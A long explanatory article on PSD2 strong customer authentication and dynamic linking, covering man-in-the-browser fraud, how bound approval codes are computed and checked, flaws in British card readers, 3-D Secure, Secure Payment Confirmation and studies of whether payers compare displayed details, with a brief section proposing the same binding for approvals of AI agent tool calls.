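# Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking under PSD2 as a precedent for approving AI agent actions

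## What European law requires when a payer approves a payment

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is an identity check that banks and other payment firms in the European Union must carry out before a customer makes an electronic payment, unless an exemption applies. The customer proves who they are with at least two independent elements, such as a PIN and a phone registered with the bank. For internet payments, the law also requires dynamic linking, which ties the proof to one amount and one payee and makes it invalid if either changes. Both rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2).

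### The attack that a good login does not stop

Suppose a customer logs in to a bank's website to pay a plumber €120, on a computer infected with a trojan. *Man-in-the-browser attack*, an entry in the wiki of the software security foundation OWASP, describes how the trojan can change the payment. The trojan has installed a browser extension that checks every page the customer opens against a list of banking sites. When the customer submits the transfer, the extension stores the details they typed and replaces them with others, such as €4,800 to a stranger. The bank cannot tell that anything has changed, because it receives an ordinary request from a customer who has logged in properly, so it makes the payment and returns a receipt. The extension puts the original details back into the receipt before it appears on the screen, so the customer sees a payment of €120 to the plumber.

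Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent the change, because it happens inside the browser, before the data leaves the computer. A stronger login doesn't prevent it either, since the right person did log in. A one-time code also fails if it proves only that the customer has the right phone or list of codes. The customer enters the code to confirm the payment to the plumber, and the bank accepts it as confirmation of the payment to the stranger.

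Criminals were doing this years before the EU legislated. *Malware that Forges Bank Statements* (Schneier, 2009) describes a trojan that erased transfers from the victim's online statement or altered the amounts and balances shown there. One reader commented that the German banks under attack already asked for a unique transaction number with each payment, and that this did not stop the trojan. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the mechanism supports it, because a unique number that isn't tied to a particular payment will confirm whatever payment it is submitted with.

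The threat was still developing when the EU published its detailed rules in March 2018. Two months later, WeLiveSecurity (2018), the news site of the security company ESET, described a trojan called BackSwap that worked through the Windows interface and simulated the user's input, without interfering with the browser's internal processes. This spared its makers many of the difficulties of injecting code into a browser.

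### The parties, the elements and Article 97

Under PSD2, the payer holds the account and allows the payment, and the payee is the intended recipient. The payment provider ("payment service provider" in the law) is the bank or other firm that holds the account or issues the card and executes the payment. The payee normally has a provider too. Sometimes the payer uses another firm's payment initiation service, which starts a payment at the payer's request from an account held with a different provider. Article 66 forbids such a firm to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. The same approval rules apply whether the payer orders a payment through this firm or directly.

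The elements used in SCA fall into three categories. Knowledge is something only the user knows, such as a password. Possession is something only the user possesses, such as a phone or card. Inherence is something the user is, in practice a biometric trait such as a fingerprint or face. The elements must be independent, so that a breach of one leaves the others reliable. If a payer keeps their PIN in a note on the phone that serves as the other element, someone who steals the phone gets both.

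*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the detailed requirements as technical standards. The European Commission based it on a draft by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for banks. Many people now order and approve a payment on the same phone, which Article 9 covers. Providers must limit the damage if someone compromises the device, including by running the software in separate secure environments and checking that nobody has altered it. To limit guessing, the standards also require providers to block the action after at most five failed attempts in a row within a given period, and a failed attempt must not reveal which element was wrong.

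Article 97(1) of PSD2 requires a provider to apply SCA when the payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or carries out any action through a remote channel that may imply a risk of payment fraud or other abuse. The last category includes actions that move no money. For example, the technical standards require SCA when a payer adds a name to a list of trusted payees.

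Article 97(2) is narrower and covers only electronic *remote* payments, which the payer initiates over the internet or through a device that can be used at a distance. For these payments, SCA must include elements that "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee". Logging in and paying by card at a shop till need no such link. The European Commission justifies the distinction in a recital to the technical standards by citing the higher risk of fraud in remote payments. The recital does not mention infected browsers, although the standards elsewhere require providers to watch for signs of malware during authentication. Still, the requirements fit the plumber's case closely.

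### The four requirements of dynamic linking

Each successful authentication must produce an authentication code. The code can be six digits in a text message, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof, and the provider chooses how to compute it. The provider may accept each code only once. Nobody should be able to forge a code, use it to work out the payer's password or other authentication elements, or derive a new code from an old one. These conditions apply to every use of SCA, and Article 5(1) adds four more for remote payments.

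Under point (a), the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. In the plumber's case, the bank has received an order for €4,800 to a stranger, so it will display those details, perhaps in an app on the payer's phone. If the trojan controls only the computer, the payer now sees the real payment and can refuse it. The provider has to offer this information, but point (a) does not oblige the payer to read it. The European Banking Authority, answering a question about payments approved in a batch, explained that the payer "should be able to check the payees list" if they wish.

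Point (b) requires the code to be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the transaction, so a code that proves only possession of a phone does not qualify.

Point (c) requires the code that the provider accepts to correspond to the original amount and to the identity of the payee the payer agreed to. It adds to point (b) by making the provider responsible for checking this. Otherwise, a provider could generate codes specific to the amount and payee but never compare them with the order it is about to execute.

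Under point (d), any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code. An attacker who captures a valid code for a €120 payment to the plumber cannot use it for a larger transfer or a different account. The rule also applies to honest mistakes. If a shop discovers after the approval that it forgot to add the delivery charge, the old code does not cover the new total.

Points (b) to (d), which govern the code, would not on their own have protected the customer with the infected browser, because the bank never received the order for €120. In its records, the original transaction is €4,800 to the stranger, and it can generate a code that matches that transaction exactly. Only the display gives the payer a chance to notice the switch, and only if the trojan cannot rewrite the display as well. Article 5(2) therefore requires providers to protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity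 of the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen through every phase of the authentication. The display also needs a bound code, because without one an attacker could let the payer approve a genuine payment and then use the approval for another one.

Article 5(3) adjusts the rule for two kinds of payment that do not have a single fixed amount and payee when the payer approves them. When a card payer agrees to let the bank block a sum because the final price is unknown, as at a hotel or an automatic fuel pump, the code must be specific to the blocked amount. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees, which the EBA interprets as requiring a link to every payee in the batch.

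The law ties the authentication code only to the amount and the payee. The code remains valid even if the goods, the delivery date, the refund terms or the payer's reason for paying differ from what the payer had in mind.

### Authentication, binding and consent

Authentication, binding and consent are separate things, although people in the industry often conflate them when they speak of a customer "authenticating a payment". PSD2 defines authentication as a procedure by which the provider verifies the identity of a user or the valid use of a payment instrument. Binding is a property of the authentication code, which either matches a given transaction or does not. Consent is an act of the payer, and under Article 64 a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the provider.

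Authentication can easily occur without consent, and consent without authentication. With the infected browser and an old-style one-time code, the bank has authenticated the right customer, but the code is not tied to a particular payment and the customer has not consented to the one that left the account. A thief who has both the phone and the PIN can pass the authentication and obtain a code that matches the exact amount of the thief's own payment, although the account holder has not consented to it. In a small online purchase that the provider exempts from SCA, the payer consents without using a code. A payer whom a caller persuades to move their savings may supply everything the law requires and still lose the money.

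If a payer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of PSD2 requires the provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. Even then, the provider's record that someone used the payment instrument does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. A log of valid codes is good evidence about devices and transactions but weaker evidence of what the payer meant to do.

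### From adoption to enforcement

Parliament and the Council adopted PSD2 on 25 November 2015. The Commission adopted the technical standards in November 2017 and published them on 13 March 2018. They came into force the next day and have applied in all member states since 14 September 2019, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *European Banking Authority Publishes Opinion on Strong Customer Authentication Deadline* (2019).

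Online card payments were not ready for strong customer authentication. In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted that national regulators might, exceptionally, give firms limited extra time, and all of them decided to do so, according to the legal news site Lexgo. Most of the firms and other stakeholders wanted 18 months, but the EBA's press release of 16 October, *EBA publishes Opinion on the deadline and process for completing the migration* (2019), announced a common deadline of 31 December 2020. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) pointed out, regulators had postponed only enforcement, and the legal duty had applied since September 2019. This explains why the trade publication Payment Expert, in *PSD3 explained*, can describe the requirements as fully in force only from 2021. Fraud figures for online cards in 2019 and 2020 therefore come from a period when the rule was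 law but regulators were not yet fully enforcing it.

The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace PSD2's conduct rules and apply directly, without each country having to write them into national law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, as Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the text on 1 December, and a final plenary vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and PSD2 and the 2018 technical standards govern until then. Payment Expert reports that the political agreement behind the PSR could change which elements SCA may combine, allowing a physical biometric, such as a fingerprint, to be paired with a behavioural one, such as typing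 rhythm.

### Approvals for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In PSD2, however, "agent" means a person or firm that acts for a payment institution. To use other software, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a function and gives details such as the address to send a message to, the folder to delete or the invoice to pay. A program around the model then runs the request. Many agent products show the user an approval prompt before running calls that could do harm, and proceed only if the user agrees.

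That user is in much the same position as the payer at the infected computer. They agree to a description of an action, and software then does something they cannot observe. The description may be the model's own summary instead of the call itself. The details may change between approval and execution, or a single approval may cover later calls that the user never saw. Payment law has dealt with a narrow version of this problem, with only two details to bind and a regulated firm to check the code, for long enough to leave a record. Approvals of agent actions could follow the same pattern. A verifier would accept a *bound approval* only for the exact action the person was shown. How much would that protect people who delegate work to agents, what burdens would it place on them, and which harms would it not prevent?

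## Computing an approval code that fits only one payment

The technical standards let each payment provider choose how to compute the authentication code. The most direct method feeds the payment details and a secret key into a mathematical function and uses the output as the code. Anyone who changes the amount needs a different code and cannot work it out without the key.

### A payment of €84.50, step by step

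Suppose a payer orders a transfer of €84.50 to account DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 and has an approval device that shares a secret key with the bank. A sound procedure has eight steps.

1. The bank chooses the fields that the code will protect. The law demands the amount and the payee, and the currency has to go with the amount.
2. The bank writes the fields in a fixed form, with the amount in cents and the account number without spaces. If one computer wrote 84.5 and another 84.50, an honest payment would fail. Separators stop the fields from running together, since "8450" followed by "123" is otherwise the same string as "845" followed by "0123".
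3. The bank adds a label for the kind of action, a transaction number it has never used before and an expiry time. The message now reads PAYMENT | EUR | 8450 | DE89370400440532013000 | 7316204 | 2026-12-05 14:35.
4. The bank sends the message to the device, which shows the amount and the payee. Once the payer has approved with a PIN or fingerprint, the device computes a *message authentication code* (MAC), a long number that depends on every character of the message and on the key. It shortens the MAC to six digits.
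5. The payer types the six digits into the bank's website, or the device sends them.
6. The bank builds the message again from the order it is about to execute and repeats the computation with its own copy of the key.
7. The bank compares its result with the digits it received and checks the expiry time.
8. If everything matches, the bank marks the transaction number as used and makes the payment.

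For key *K* and message *m*, the code is MAC(*K*, *m*) mod 1,000,000, the remainder after dividing the MAC by a million. HOTP, a widely used internet standard for one-time passwords, first shortens the MAC to a 31-bit number and requires a code of at least six digits, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. If the 31-bit number were 1,284,391,607, the six-digit code would be 391607. The invented codes below show how the bank checks 391607 when it receives it.

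| Order the bank is about to execute | Code the bank computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €84.50 to the original account | 391607 | Accept |
| €845.00 to the original account | 052718 | Reject |
| €84.50 to a stranger's account | 768340 | Reject |
| The original order, submitted again | 391607, but the transaction number is used | Reject |

In step 6 the bank must recompute the code from the order it will execute. If it instead used details that arrived with the code, an attacker could pass the check with the details the payer approved and have the bank execute a different order.

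The technical standards require each payment code to be single-use but don't set a lifetime for it, so the bank chooses when it expires. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen code can be used.

### The chance of a lucky guess

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an altered payment has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the same code as the original. To that small extent, a six-digit code doesn't meet the rule that any change to the payment must invalidate the code. An attacker without the key can't compute codes offline to find an alteration that matches, and can only test a guess by submitting it to the bank.

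Since the bank must block the action after at most five failed attempts in a row, an attacker guessing the six-digit code for one account has a five in a million, or one in 200,000, chance of success per round. An attacker who made five guesses at each of 1,000 accounts would have about a 0.5% chance of getting into at least one. The block may be temporary. The European Commission leaves its length and the number of retries to the provider, who must set them according to the risk. A bank that unblocked accounts after a minute would lose much of the protection that six digits provide.

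A digital signature is practically impossible to guess. The device signs the message with a private key that only it holds, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A signature is too long for a person to type, so the device must be able to send it to the bank.

### Where each design keeps the key

Banks and card companies have implemented the eight steps in several ways, which differ mainly in where the secret is stored and how much of the payment the code covers.

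| Design | Where the key is | Who computes | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Bank's server, or no key if the code is random | Bank | The payment the bank has stored with the code |
| British card reader (2009) | Chip of the bank card, with a copy at the bank | Card | Amount and account number at Barclays; last four digits of the account at NatWest |
| Optical token | Token | Token | Payment details the bank put in the image |
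| Bank app | Phone | Phone | Payment details the bank sent to the phone |
| 3-D Secure (Visa) | Card issuer's systems | Card issuer's server | Merchant name, purchase amount and date |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Payer's device | Payer's device | Amount, currency, payee's name or web address, and card shown |

A code sent by text message doesn't need a MAC. The bank generates six random digits, stores them with the order for €84.50 and texts them to the payer. When the payer enters the digits, the bank looks up the order stored with them. The link between code and payment is an entry in the bank's database, which nobody outside the bank can alter.

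The weakness is in how the code is delivered. The US standards agency NIST describes a secret of this kind as one that the verifier generates and sends separately to the user's device to check that the user has the device. According to the EBA's *Qualification of SMS OTP as an authentication factor*, the possession element is typically the SIM card, not the message. Anyone who persuades the phone company to issue a new SIM card for the number therefore gains the possession element. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Optimised to Fail*, recount a South African case in which criminals already had the online banking credentials of an institute's finance chief. They used counterfeit identification to get a replacement SIM card from a phone shop, then took 90,460 rand, about £6,000. Linking the code to the amount and payee would not have helped, because the criminals ordered the payment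 themselves and received the right code for it.

Text messages also travel without encryption that the bank controls. A questioner raised this with the EBA and added that flaws in the signalling system between phone networks allow interception. The EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* still permits texts. If the message contains the authentication code or the payment details, the bank must take all necessary measures to protect them, but the answer does not specify which measures would be enough. If the message contains only a one-time password and the bank creates the authentication code elsewhere, the duty to protect the payment details does not extend to the text. The bank must then show the payer the amount and payee somewhere else, and if it uses the browser, they appear on the screen that the trojan controls.

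### What the British card readers left out

A card reader lets the payer compute the code on a device that isn't connected to their computer. British banks gave customers such readers but kept the protocol secret, so Drimer and colleagues worked it out by recording the traffic between cards and readers and by imitating both. The bank card's chip held the cryptographic key. In the mode for signing payments, the payer inserted the card and typed a PIN, the payee's account number and the amount. The card computed a MAC over the account number, the amount, a transaction counter and a marker showing that the PIN was correct. The reader displayed some of the MAC's bits as a decimal number, and the bank repeated the computation to check it.

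The researchers judged the principle sound but the execution badly flawed. The flaws show what happens when a designer skimps on one of the eight steps.

To get an approval code, NatWest customers typed an eight-digit number made up of four random digits and the last four digits of the payee's account. The code did not cover the amount, so a trojan could have changed €84.50 to €8,450 without invalidating it. The four account digits also offered limited protection, because one account in every 10,000 shares a given ending, and a fraudster with many accounts might own a match.

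The shared protocol put the bank's random challenge and the payee's account number in the same slot, with no label to tell them apart. A code for a payment of £0 to account 12345678 was therefore also a valid answer to the challenge 12345678. An attacker could have asked a customer to make a £0 "test transaction" and used the resulting code to answer a challenge from the bank. The researchers considered the risk low at the time because only the Barclays reader accepted a zero amount and Barclays did not use challenges.

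Barclays left the bank's fresh number out of the calculation. The card's counter prevented anyone from using a code twice, but the bank could not tell whether the card had computed it a minute or a week earlier. A criminal could have used a tampered shop terminal to collect codes from a customer's card during what looked like an ordinary purchase, then used them later, provided the customer had not logged in to online banking in the meantime.

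NatWest did send a fresh number each time, but its four digits were too few. Suppose a tampered terminal collects the card's answers to 100 of the 10,000 possible numbers, and the criminal later asks the bank's website for 100 challenges. Each challenge has a 1% chance of matching a number the terminal has already used, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The banks also cut the MAC to different lengths. NatWest kept 20 bits, which allow about a million values. Barclays kept 17 bits, which allow 131,072 values, so five guesses would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of success.

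A German version of the reader avoided several of these faults. The bank's challenge began with a prefix that identified the kind of transaction, and the card included the prefix in the computation. The reader could then display "account number" where the Barclays reader displayed only "REF:". The challenge could also include a random number of up to seven digits. Drimer and colleagues traced many of the British flaws to the wish to save customers typing. *Designed to Fail* (2012) identifies another problem with short challenges on readers of this type. Eight digits leave little room for a message the user can understand, and when the digits are random, the user has no real idea what they are authorising.

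### Tokens and apps that receive the details themselves

With an optical token, the payer doesn't have to type the payment details into the token. An article by the security vendor OneSpan on the site of Helsinki Fintech's *PSD2* describes the steps. The payer enters the payment in the browser, and the bank's server encrypts the details and sends them back as a coloured pattern on the screen. The token photographs the pattern, decrypts it and displays the amount and payee. After the payer enters a PIN, the token computes the code with a key it stores. A trojan in the browser can block the pattern or replace it with an old one, but it cannot create a new one without the encryption key.

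A bank app works similarly, but the bank sends the payment details to the phone in an encrypted notification. The app shows them, the payer approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone computes the code and returns it over the internet. Because nobody has to type the code, it can be a full-length signature. The drawback is that the key is stored on a general-purpose device, often the same one on which the payer ordered the payment.

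Both designs look better than the readers as described, but the descriptions come from interested parties. OneSpan sells this kind of technology, and it argues in its article that text messages would need an app to decrypt them, which defeats their purpose. Drimer and colleagues also recommended Cronto's optical system, and disclosed that Murdoch worked for the firm part-time. The technical argument doesn't depend on their endorsement, since a camera can read a full account number and a long random number that would be impractical to type on a keypad.

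### Card purchases through 3-D Secure

In an online card purchase, the shop's request for money reaches the card issuer through the card network, so the proof of the payer's approval has to take the same route. The card industry's protocol for this is 3-D Secure, specified by the industry body EMVCo. The issuer's server checks the cardholder's identity, perhaps with a texted code or an app, and then generates a separate code that the cardholder never sees. Visa calls this code the Cardholder Authentication Verification Value. The shop or its bank must include it in the payment request, and the issuer can check it against the details of that request.

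According to Visa's *CAVV Version 7 Required for Use with EMV 3DS* (2020), version 7 of the CAVV added the merchant's name and the purchase amount, partly to support dynamic linking. Issuers in Europe could keep using an older version until 17 October 2020, thirteen months after the legal duty began. Before then, an issuer could have linked the value to the payment in its own records, but the value itself did not have to contain the amount.

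The protection differs from that of a bank transfer in two ways. The payee appears as a merchant name instead of an account number, so the code is only as specific as the name. The value can also record that the shop only *attempted* authentication, so an issuer would be wrong to treat every valid value as a cardholder's approval.

### Secure Payment Confirmation in the browser

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is working on a design in which the payer's device signs the card payment. It builds on passkeys, the key pairs that many sites use for logging in without a password. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes a purchase in which the shop asks the card issuer for a random challenge and the identifiers of the payer's passkeys, then passes these to the browser with the amount and the payee. The browser displays the payment in its own window, which code on the shop's page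 cannot bypass, and the payer unlocks the passkey. The device then signs the challenge, the amount and currency, the payee's name or web address, and the card details displayed. The shop forwards the signature to the issuer.

The shop supplies the details that the payer sees, so a dishonest shop could tell the bank that the purchase costs $100 and have the browser display $1. The signature covers the $1, so the bank will catch the difference if it compares the signed total with the shop's request, but not if it checks only that the signature is genuine. The draft therefore requires the bank to check each signed field against the payment it expects.

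The signed message also contains a type, "payment.get", which marks it as a payment approval. The bank's login page must check the type and refuse payment signatures. Otherwise a malicious shop could send a payment signature to the login page and get into the customer's account. The British readers had the same problem, because challenges could be confused with account numbers. The remedy in both cases is to include the kind of action being approved in the signed message.

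Banks could already put payment details in the challenge field of an ordinary passkey login, but the W3C considers that a misuse of the field, which is meant to stop attackers from replaying an old signature. Each bank would probably also have to invent its own format, and browsers have no agreed way to display the contents. Many ordinary passkeys synchronise across a person's devices, so they may not satisfy regulators as proof that the payer holds a particular device. The draft adds a second key that the browser ties to a single device, so the bank receives two signatures.

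The draft, dated 2 July 2026, is not yet a finished standard and needs two independent browser implementations that work together before it can advance. Chrome has an implementation, and in March 2026 a Google participant told the W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) that Chrome would also let sites check which features it supports. The July draft lets sites check for only one feature, the ability to store the device-bound key in secure hardware.

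### Part of an account number, and a server far from the payer

The EBA has had to decide how far such designs may depart from a code that a payer's device computes over the full payment details. For example, some tokens have only number keys, so the payer cannot type the letters that an international account number (IBAN) often contains. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows the code to include a meaningful part of the IBAN, "or none at all", provided that the four requirements of Article 5(1) are met.

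A bank may leave the IBAN out of the code and still make the code specific to the payee, as the rule requires. For example, it can text the payer a random number that its database assigns to one payee and one amount, and refuse that number for any other order. A code computed over a fragment of the IBAN is harder to defend on its own. If the code covers only the last four digits, an attacker could substitute any account with the same ending and the code would still match, although the law requires any change of payee to invalidate it. The bank would need a stored record of the full account number to prevent this.

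Another question came from an industry group working on transfers by phone, where the payer sometimes authenticates before the phone knows the amount and the payee. The EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking has to take place* does not require the payer's device to compute the code. The bank or another party may generate it at any stage before the payer finally authorises the payment. The provider must still protect the payment details and their display throughout. This lets banks choose cheap designs with central servers, but the proof then depends on the server's security and its operator's honesty.

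### Batches

A company may approve its whole payroll with one code. The bank must then link that code to every payee, even in a file of thousands. According to the EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, changing, adding or deleting any account number must invalidate the code.

A *hash function* reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. The device computes the code from the total and the payment file's fingerprint, so replacing one employee's account among 5,000 changes both the fingerprint and the code. Displaying 5,000 payees is harder than computing the code, and the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* requires only that the payer be able to check the list.

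Article 5(3) requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total and the payees, but does not mention the individual amounts. If a batch pays €2,000 to one employee and €3,000 to another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. A code that covered only what Article 5(3) lists would remain valid. OneSpan recommends hashing all the transactions in the batch, which would expose the swap.

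### When the final price is not yet known

A MAC can test only whether two messages are identical, which is a problem when the price may change after approval. The European Banking Federation gave the example of online groceries. A customer approves a provisional total in the evening, but at four in the morning a worker weighs the vegetables and replaces out-of-stock items, when the customer is no longer there to approve the new total. Hotels and travel firms have similar problems.

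The federation wanted the original approval to cover a reasonable increase, as long as the customer had agreed beforehand that the price might change. It argued that a second authentication would not make a legitimate purchase any safer, and that customers already have a right to a refund if the final amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. Charging the increase as a separate payment would double the transaction costs and confuse people reading their statements.

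The EBA's *Dynamic linking* requires the final amount to equal the approved one if the parties know the exact price in advance. If they do not, the bank may execute a card payment up to the approved amount without asking the payer again. For a higher sum, it must either apply strong customer authentication to the final amount or decline the payment.

Suppose the groceries come to about €84.50 and the shop asks the customer to approve up to €95. The code covers €95. If the final bill is €88.20, the bank checks the code against €95, then separately checks that the bill is not more than €95. A bill of €97.10 would need a new approval.

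Sometimes the bank blocks the approved sum on the customer's account until the final price is known. The federation complained that this ties up the customer's money. The EBA's answer eases this problem by applying the same ceiling to card payments for which the bank blocks no money.

The federation's concern about inconvenience was reasonable, but its security argument assumed that the purchase was legitimate, which the bank cannot know when a higher amount arrives. Under its proposal, a dishonest shop could have raised the price after the approval and left the customer to claim the money back. With a ceiling, the customer agrees to a limit before any money moves. However, shops then have a reason to ask for high ceilings, and the code does not restrict how high they can be.

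### What a valid code proves

When the check succeeds, the bank knows that someone who could use the key or read the text message produced the code for this amount and payee. If the bank supplied a fresh transaction number, it also knows that the code is recent, and its records show that nobody has used the code before.

The code's value as evidence to anyone other than the bank depends on the design. If the bank and the customer's device share a key, the bank can compute every code that the device can, so a code in the bank's files does not prove to a court that the device was involved. A signature is stronger evidence because the bank holds only the public key. Even then, the bank has to show that the private key never left the device and that the right person registered it.

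No design identifies the person who pressed the button. The South African thieves passed the check with a replacement SIM card. The British readers made robbery easier, as Drimer and colleagues warned, because anyone holding a stolen card could use one to check whether the victim had given the right PIN. A robber no longer had to force the victim to go to a cash machine to check it.

A code also does not prove that the payer saw what the bank believes they saw. Secure Payment Confirmation protects the display from a malicious web page, but malware that has taken over the browser could show one amount and sign another. After a successful check, the bank knows only that a device signed certain details after someone unlocked it. The bank infers that the user consented, although the W3C describes it as knowing this.

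The code is also tied to an account number or a merchant name, not to the person the payer means to pay. A fraudulent website could tell a Barclays customer to type a certain number after the prompt "REF:" and then enter an amount. That number would be the fraudster's account number, and the card would compute a valid code for the payment.

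## Showing the payer what is being approved

A payer can approve the wrong payment even when the authentication code is valid. Malware may display false details, the payer may not read the true details, or the payer may read a genuine account number without knowing whose account it is. These failures need different remedies, and the technical standards concentrate on the false display.

### What Articles 5(2) and 9 require

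Under Article 5(2), the bank must keep the payment details and their display confidential, genuine and unaltered throughout authentication. It would not meet this requirement if its app first showed the right payee but malware could change the name before the payer pressed "approve".

The article does not specify where the bank should display the payment. A separate card reader or phone is safer than a browser, because a trojan can change what the browser displays.

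Customers who do everything on one phone have no such second screen. Article 9 allows this if the bank acts to "mitigate" the risk of a compromised phone. The bank must separate the software, check for alterations, and have a way to limit the consequences of any that have happened. For example, its app might refuse to approve payments on a phone with a modified operating system.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) objects that PSD2 does not prevent malware attacks, because it lets both authentication elements run on one device. A phone can display the payment from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot reach, but the paper notes that attackers have broken into such environments before. The objection is fair, although Article 9 only requires providers to reduce the risk. In effect, the European Commission accepted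 some risk so that people could bank using only a phone.

### A second device, a second app or a text message

The safest place to show the details is a dedicated device such as a card reader, which has its own screen and so few functions that malware has little to attack. In 2009 Drimer and colleagues described the ideal as a signing device with a trustworthy display, a secure way for the customer to approve and tamper-resistant storage for the key. Such devices typically cost $100 or more, so banks issued cheaper readers that worked with the customer's bank card.

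The drawback of a separate device is having to carry it. Many of the 11 British banks covered in *They brought in the horrible key ring thing!* (2015) relied on hardware tokens in the summer of 2014, and the paper's title suggests that customers disliked them. Drimer and colleagues expected some customers to replace the reader with a program on their computer, since the reader was inconvenient and contained no secret. If a customer then connected the bank card to an infected computer, the malware could access both the card and the PIN.

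Banks moved from dedicated hardware to phone apps. *AppTAN (In)Security*, by Haupert and Müller, explains that German banks wanted better security and usability than the hardware could give them. The new apps let customers order a payment and confirm it on the same phone. A bank might provide two apps, one for each step, but malware that controls the phone can interfere with both.

An approval app can therefore be strong or weak depending on which device the customer uses to order the payment. *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* calls the procedure true two-factor authentication when the customer orders on a laptop and confirms in the app, and "pseudo" authentication when both steps happen on one phone. In *PhotoTAN banking on mobile devices is not secure*, a 2016 statement from the two researchers' German university, FAU, Haupert said that the weakness applied in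 principle to every app-based procedure. The researchers recommended a dedicated code generator, which they considered small enough to carry.

That criticism is ten years old, and banks have since hardened their apps. The Swiss security firm cnlab (2025) rates protection against malware as high when customers bank on a computer and approve on a phone, even though malware is common on computers. It rates protection as medium when they do both on one phone. Phones rarely catch malware, but the customer has no independent second device. Hardening protects the app against some other attacks, such as a fake bank server. On this assessment, Haupert and Müller were right about the design, but infected phones are uncommon enough that the weakness is tolerable for many customers.

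Phones also remain exposed to overlay attacks, in which malware draws a false window over the banking app. Kiakolaie (2024) argued that users had no way to spot such a window when technical safeguards failed, and tested a method they could use during a payment.

A text message needs no app or token, and for someone banking on a computer it delivers the payment details through a separate channel. But in a June 2018 comment on *Security code AutoFill*, a post on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, Haupert argued that texts could not satisfy the technical standards because they do not keep the details confidential. Someone replied that 94% of British adults had a mobile phone but only 76% had a smartphone, so some customers would have no affordable alternative to texts. The EBA has since permitted them.

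Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a German consumer advice centre, rates card readers very high for security and most phone apms high, and considers codes sent by text message technically outdated. It advises customers to always use two devices. A second device protects less if the customer does not compare the details or if the approval device is the infected one. Hackenjos and colleagues analysed each case, assuming that the attacker can also obtain the customer's password by phishing.

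| Design | Infected computer, payer compares details | Infected computer, payer does not compare | Infected approval device, payer compares details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reader | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| App that scans a code from the computer's screen | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| FIDO2D, their own proposal | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |

The first two designs differ more in practice than in the table, because a card reader is unlikely to be infected. If the phone is infected, an attacker who knows the password can log in from elsewhere, order a payment and approve it on the victim's phone without the victim having a chance to compare anything. FIDO2D prevents this by storing one key on the computer and another on the phone, and the bank makes the payment only if both devices have signed. Hackenjos and colleagues proved in a formal model that an attacker must take over both devices to get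 a false payment through.

The proof assumes that the payer compares the details. Without that assumption, FIDO2D fails like the other designs when the computer is infected, because the phone correctly shows a payment of €4,800 to the stranger and the payer approves it anyway.

### Do payers compare the details?

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested whether payers notice altered payment details when the bank texts them with a code. They built a simulated online bank and asked participants to make payments as customers, according to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*. Each text contained a code and the payment details as the bank had received them. In some payments the researchers changed the payee's account number, as a trojan would, so a careful participant could find the change by reading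 the text.

The attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the researchers altered one digit out of eight, and 21% of the time when they altered much of the number. iTnews describes the larger alteration as five or more digits, while *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes it as half the digits. The 2010 summary does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

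The 21% is the more useful figure for bank transfers because a thief needs a real account, and its number will usually differ from the intended one in many places. An IBAN also contains two check digits, so changing any single digit makes it invalid. But IBANs are long (22 characters in Germany), and Alzomai and colleagues expected the extra length to make comparison harder.

Participants in the experiment did not risk their own money, which may have made them careless. But they made only a handful of payments, whereas a real customer may approve hundreds over several years without ever seeing a false one. Alzomai and colleagues thought that repeated checking would become tedious and lead to apathy. Hackenjos and colleagues warn that asking for approval of too many actions causes fatigue and drastically reduces the benefit.

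Four out of five participants noticed a large change, so a display on a separate device is far better than none. But it is a poor basis for assuming that a customer who entered the code checked the payment. Alzomai and colleagues considered that assumption unreasonable if a significant share of customers could not use the method correctly.

### When the phone fills in the code

A customer who copies a code from a text has to at least glance at the message. In 2018 Apple removed that step with a feature that finds the code in an incoming text and offers to enter it with one tap. This is convenient for logging in, where only the code matters, but it also lets a customer send the code for a payment without seeing the amount or the payee.

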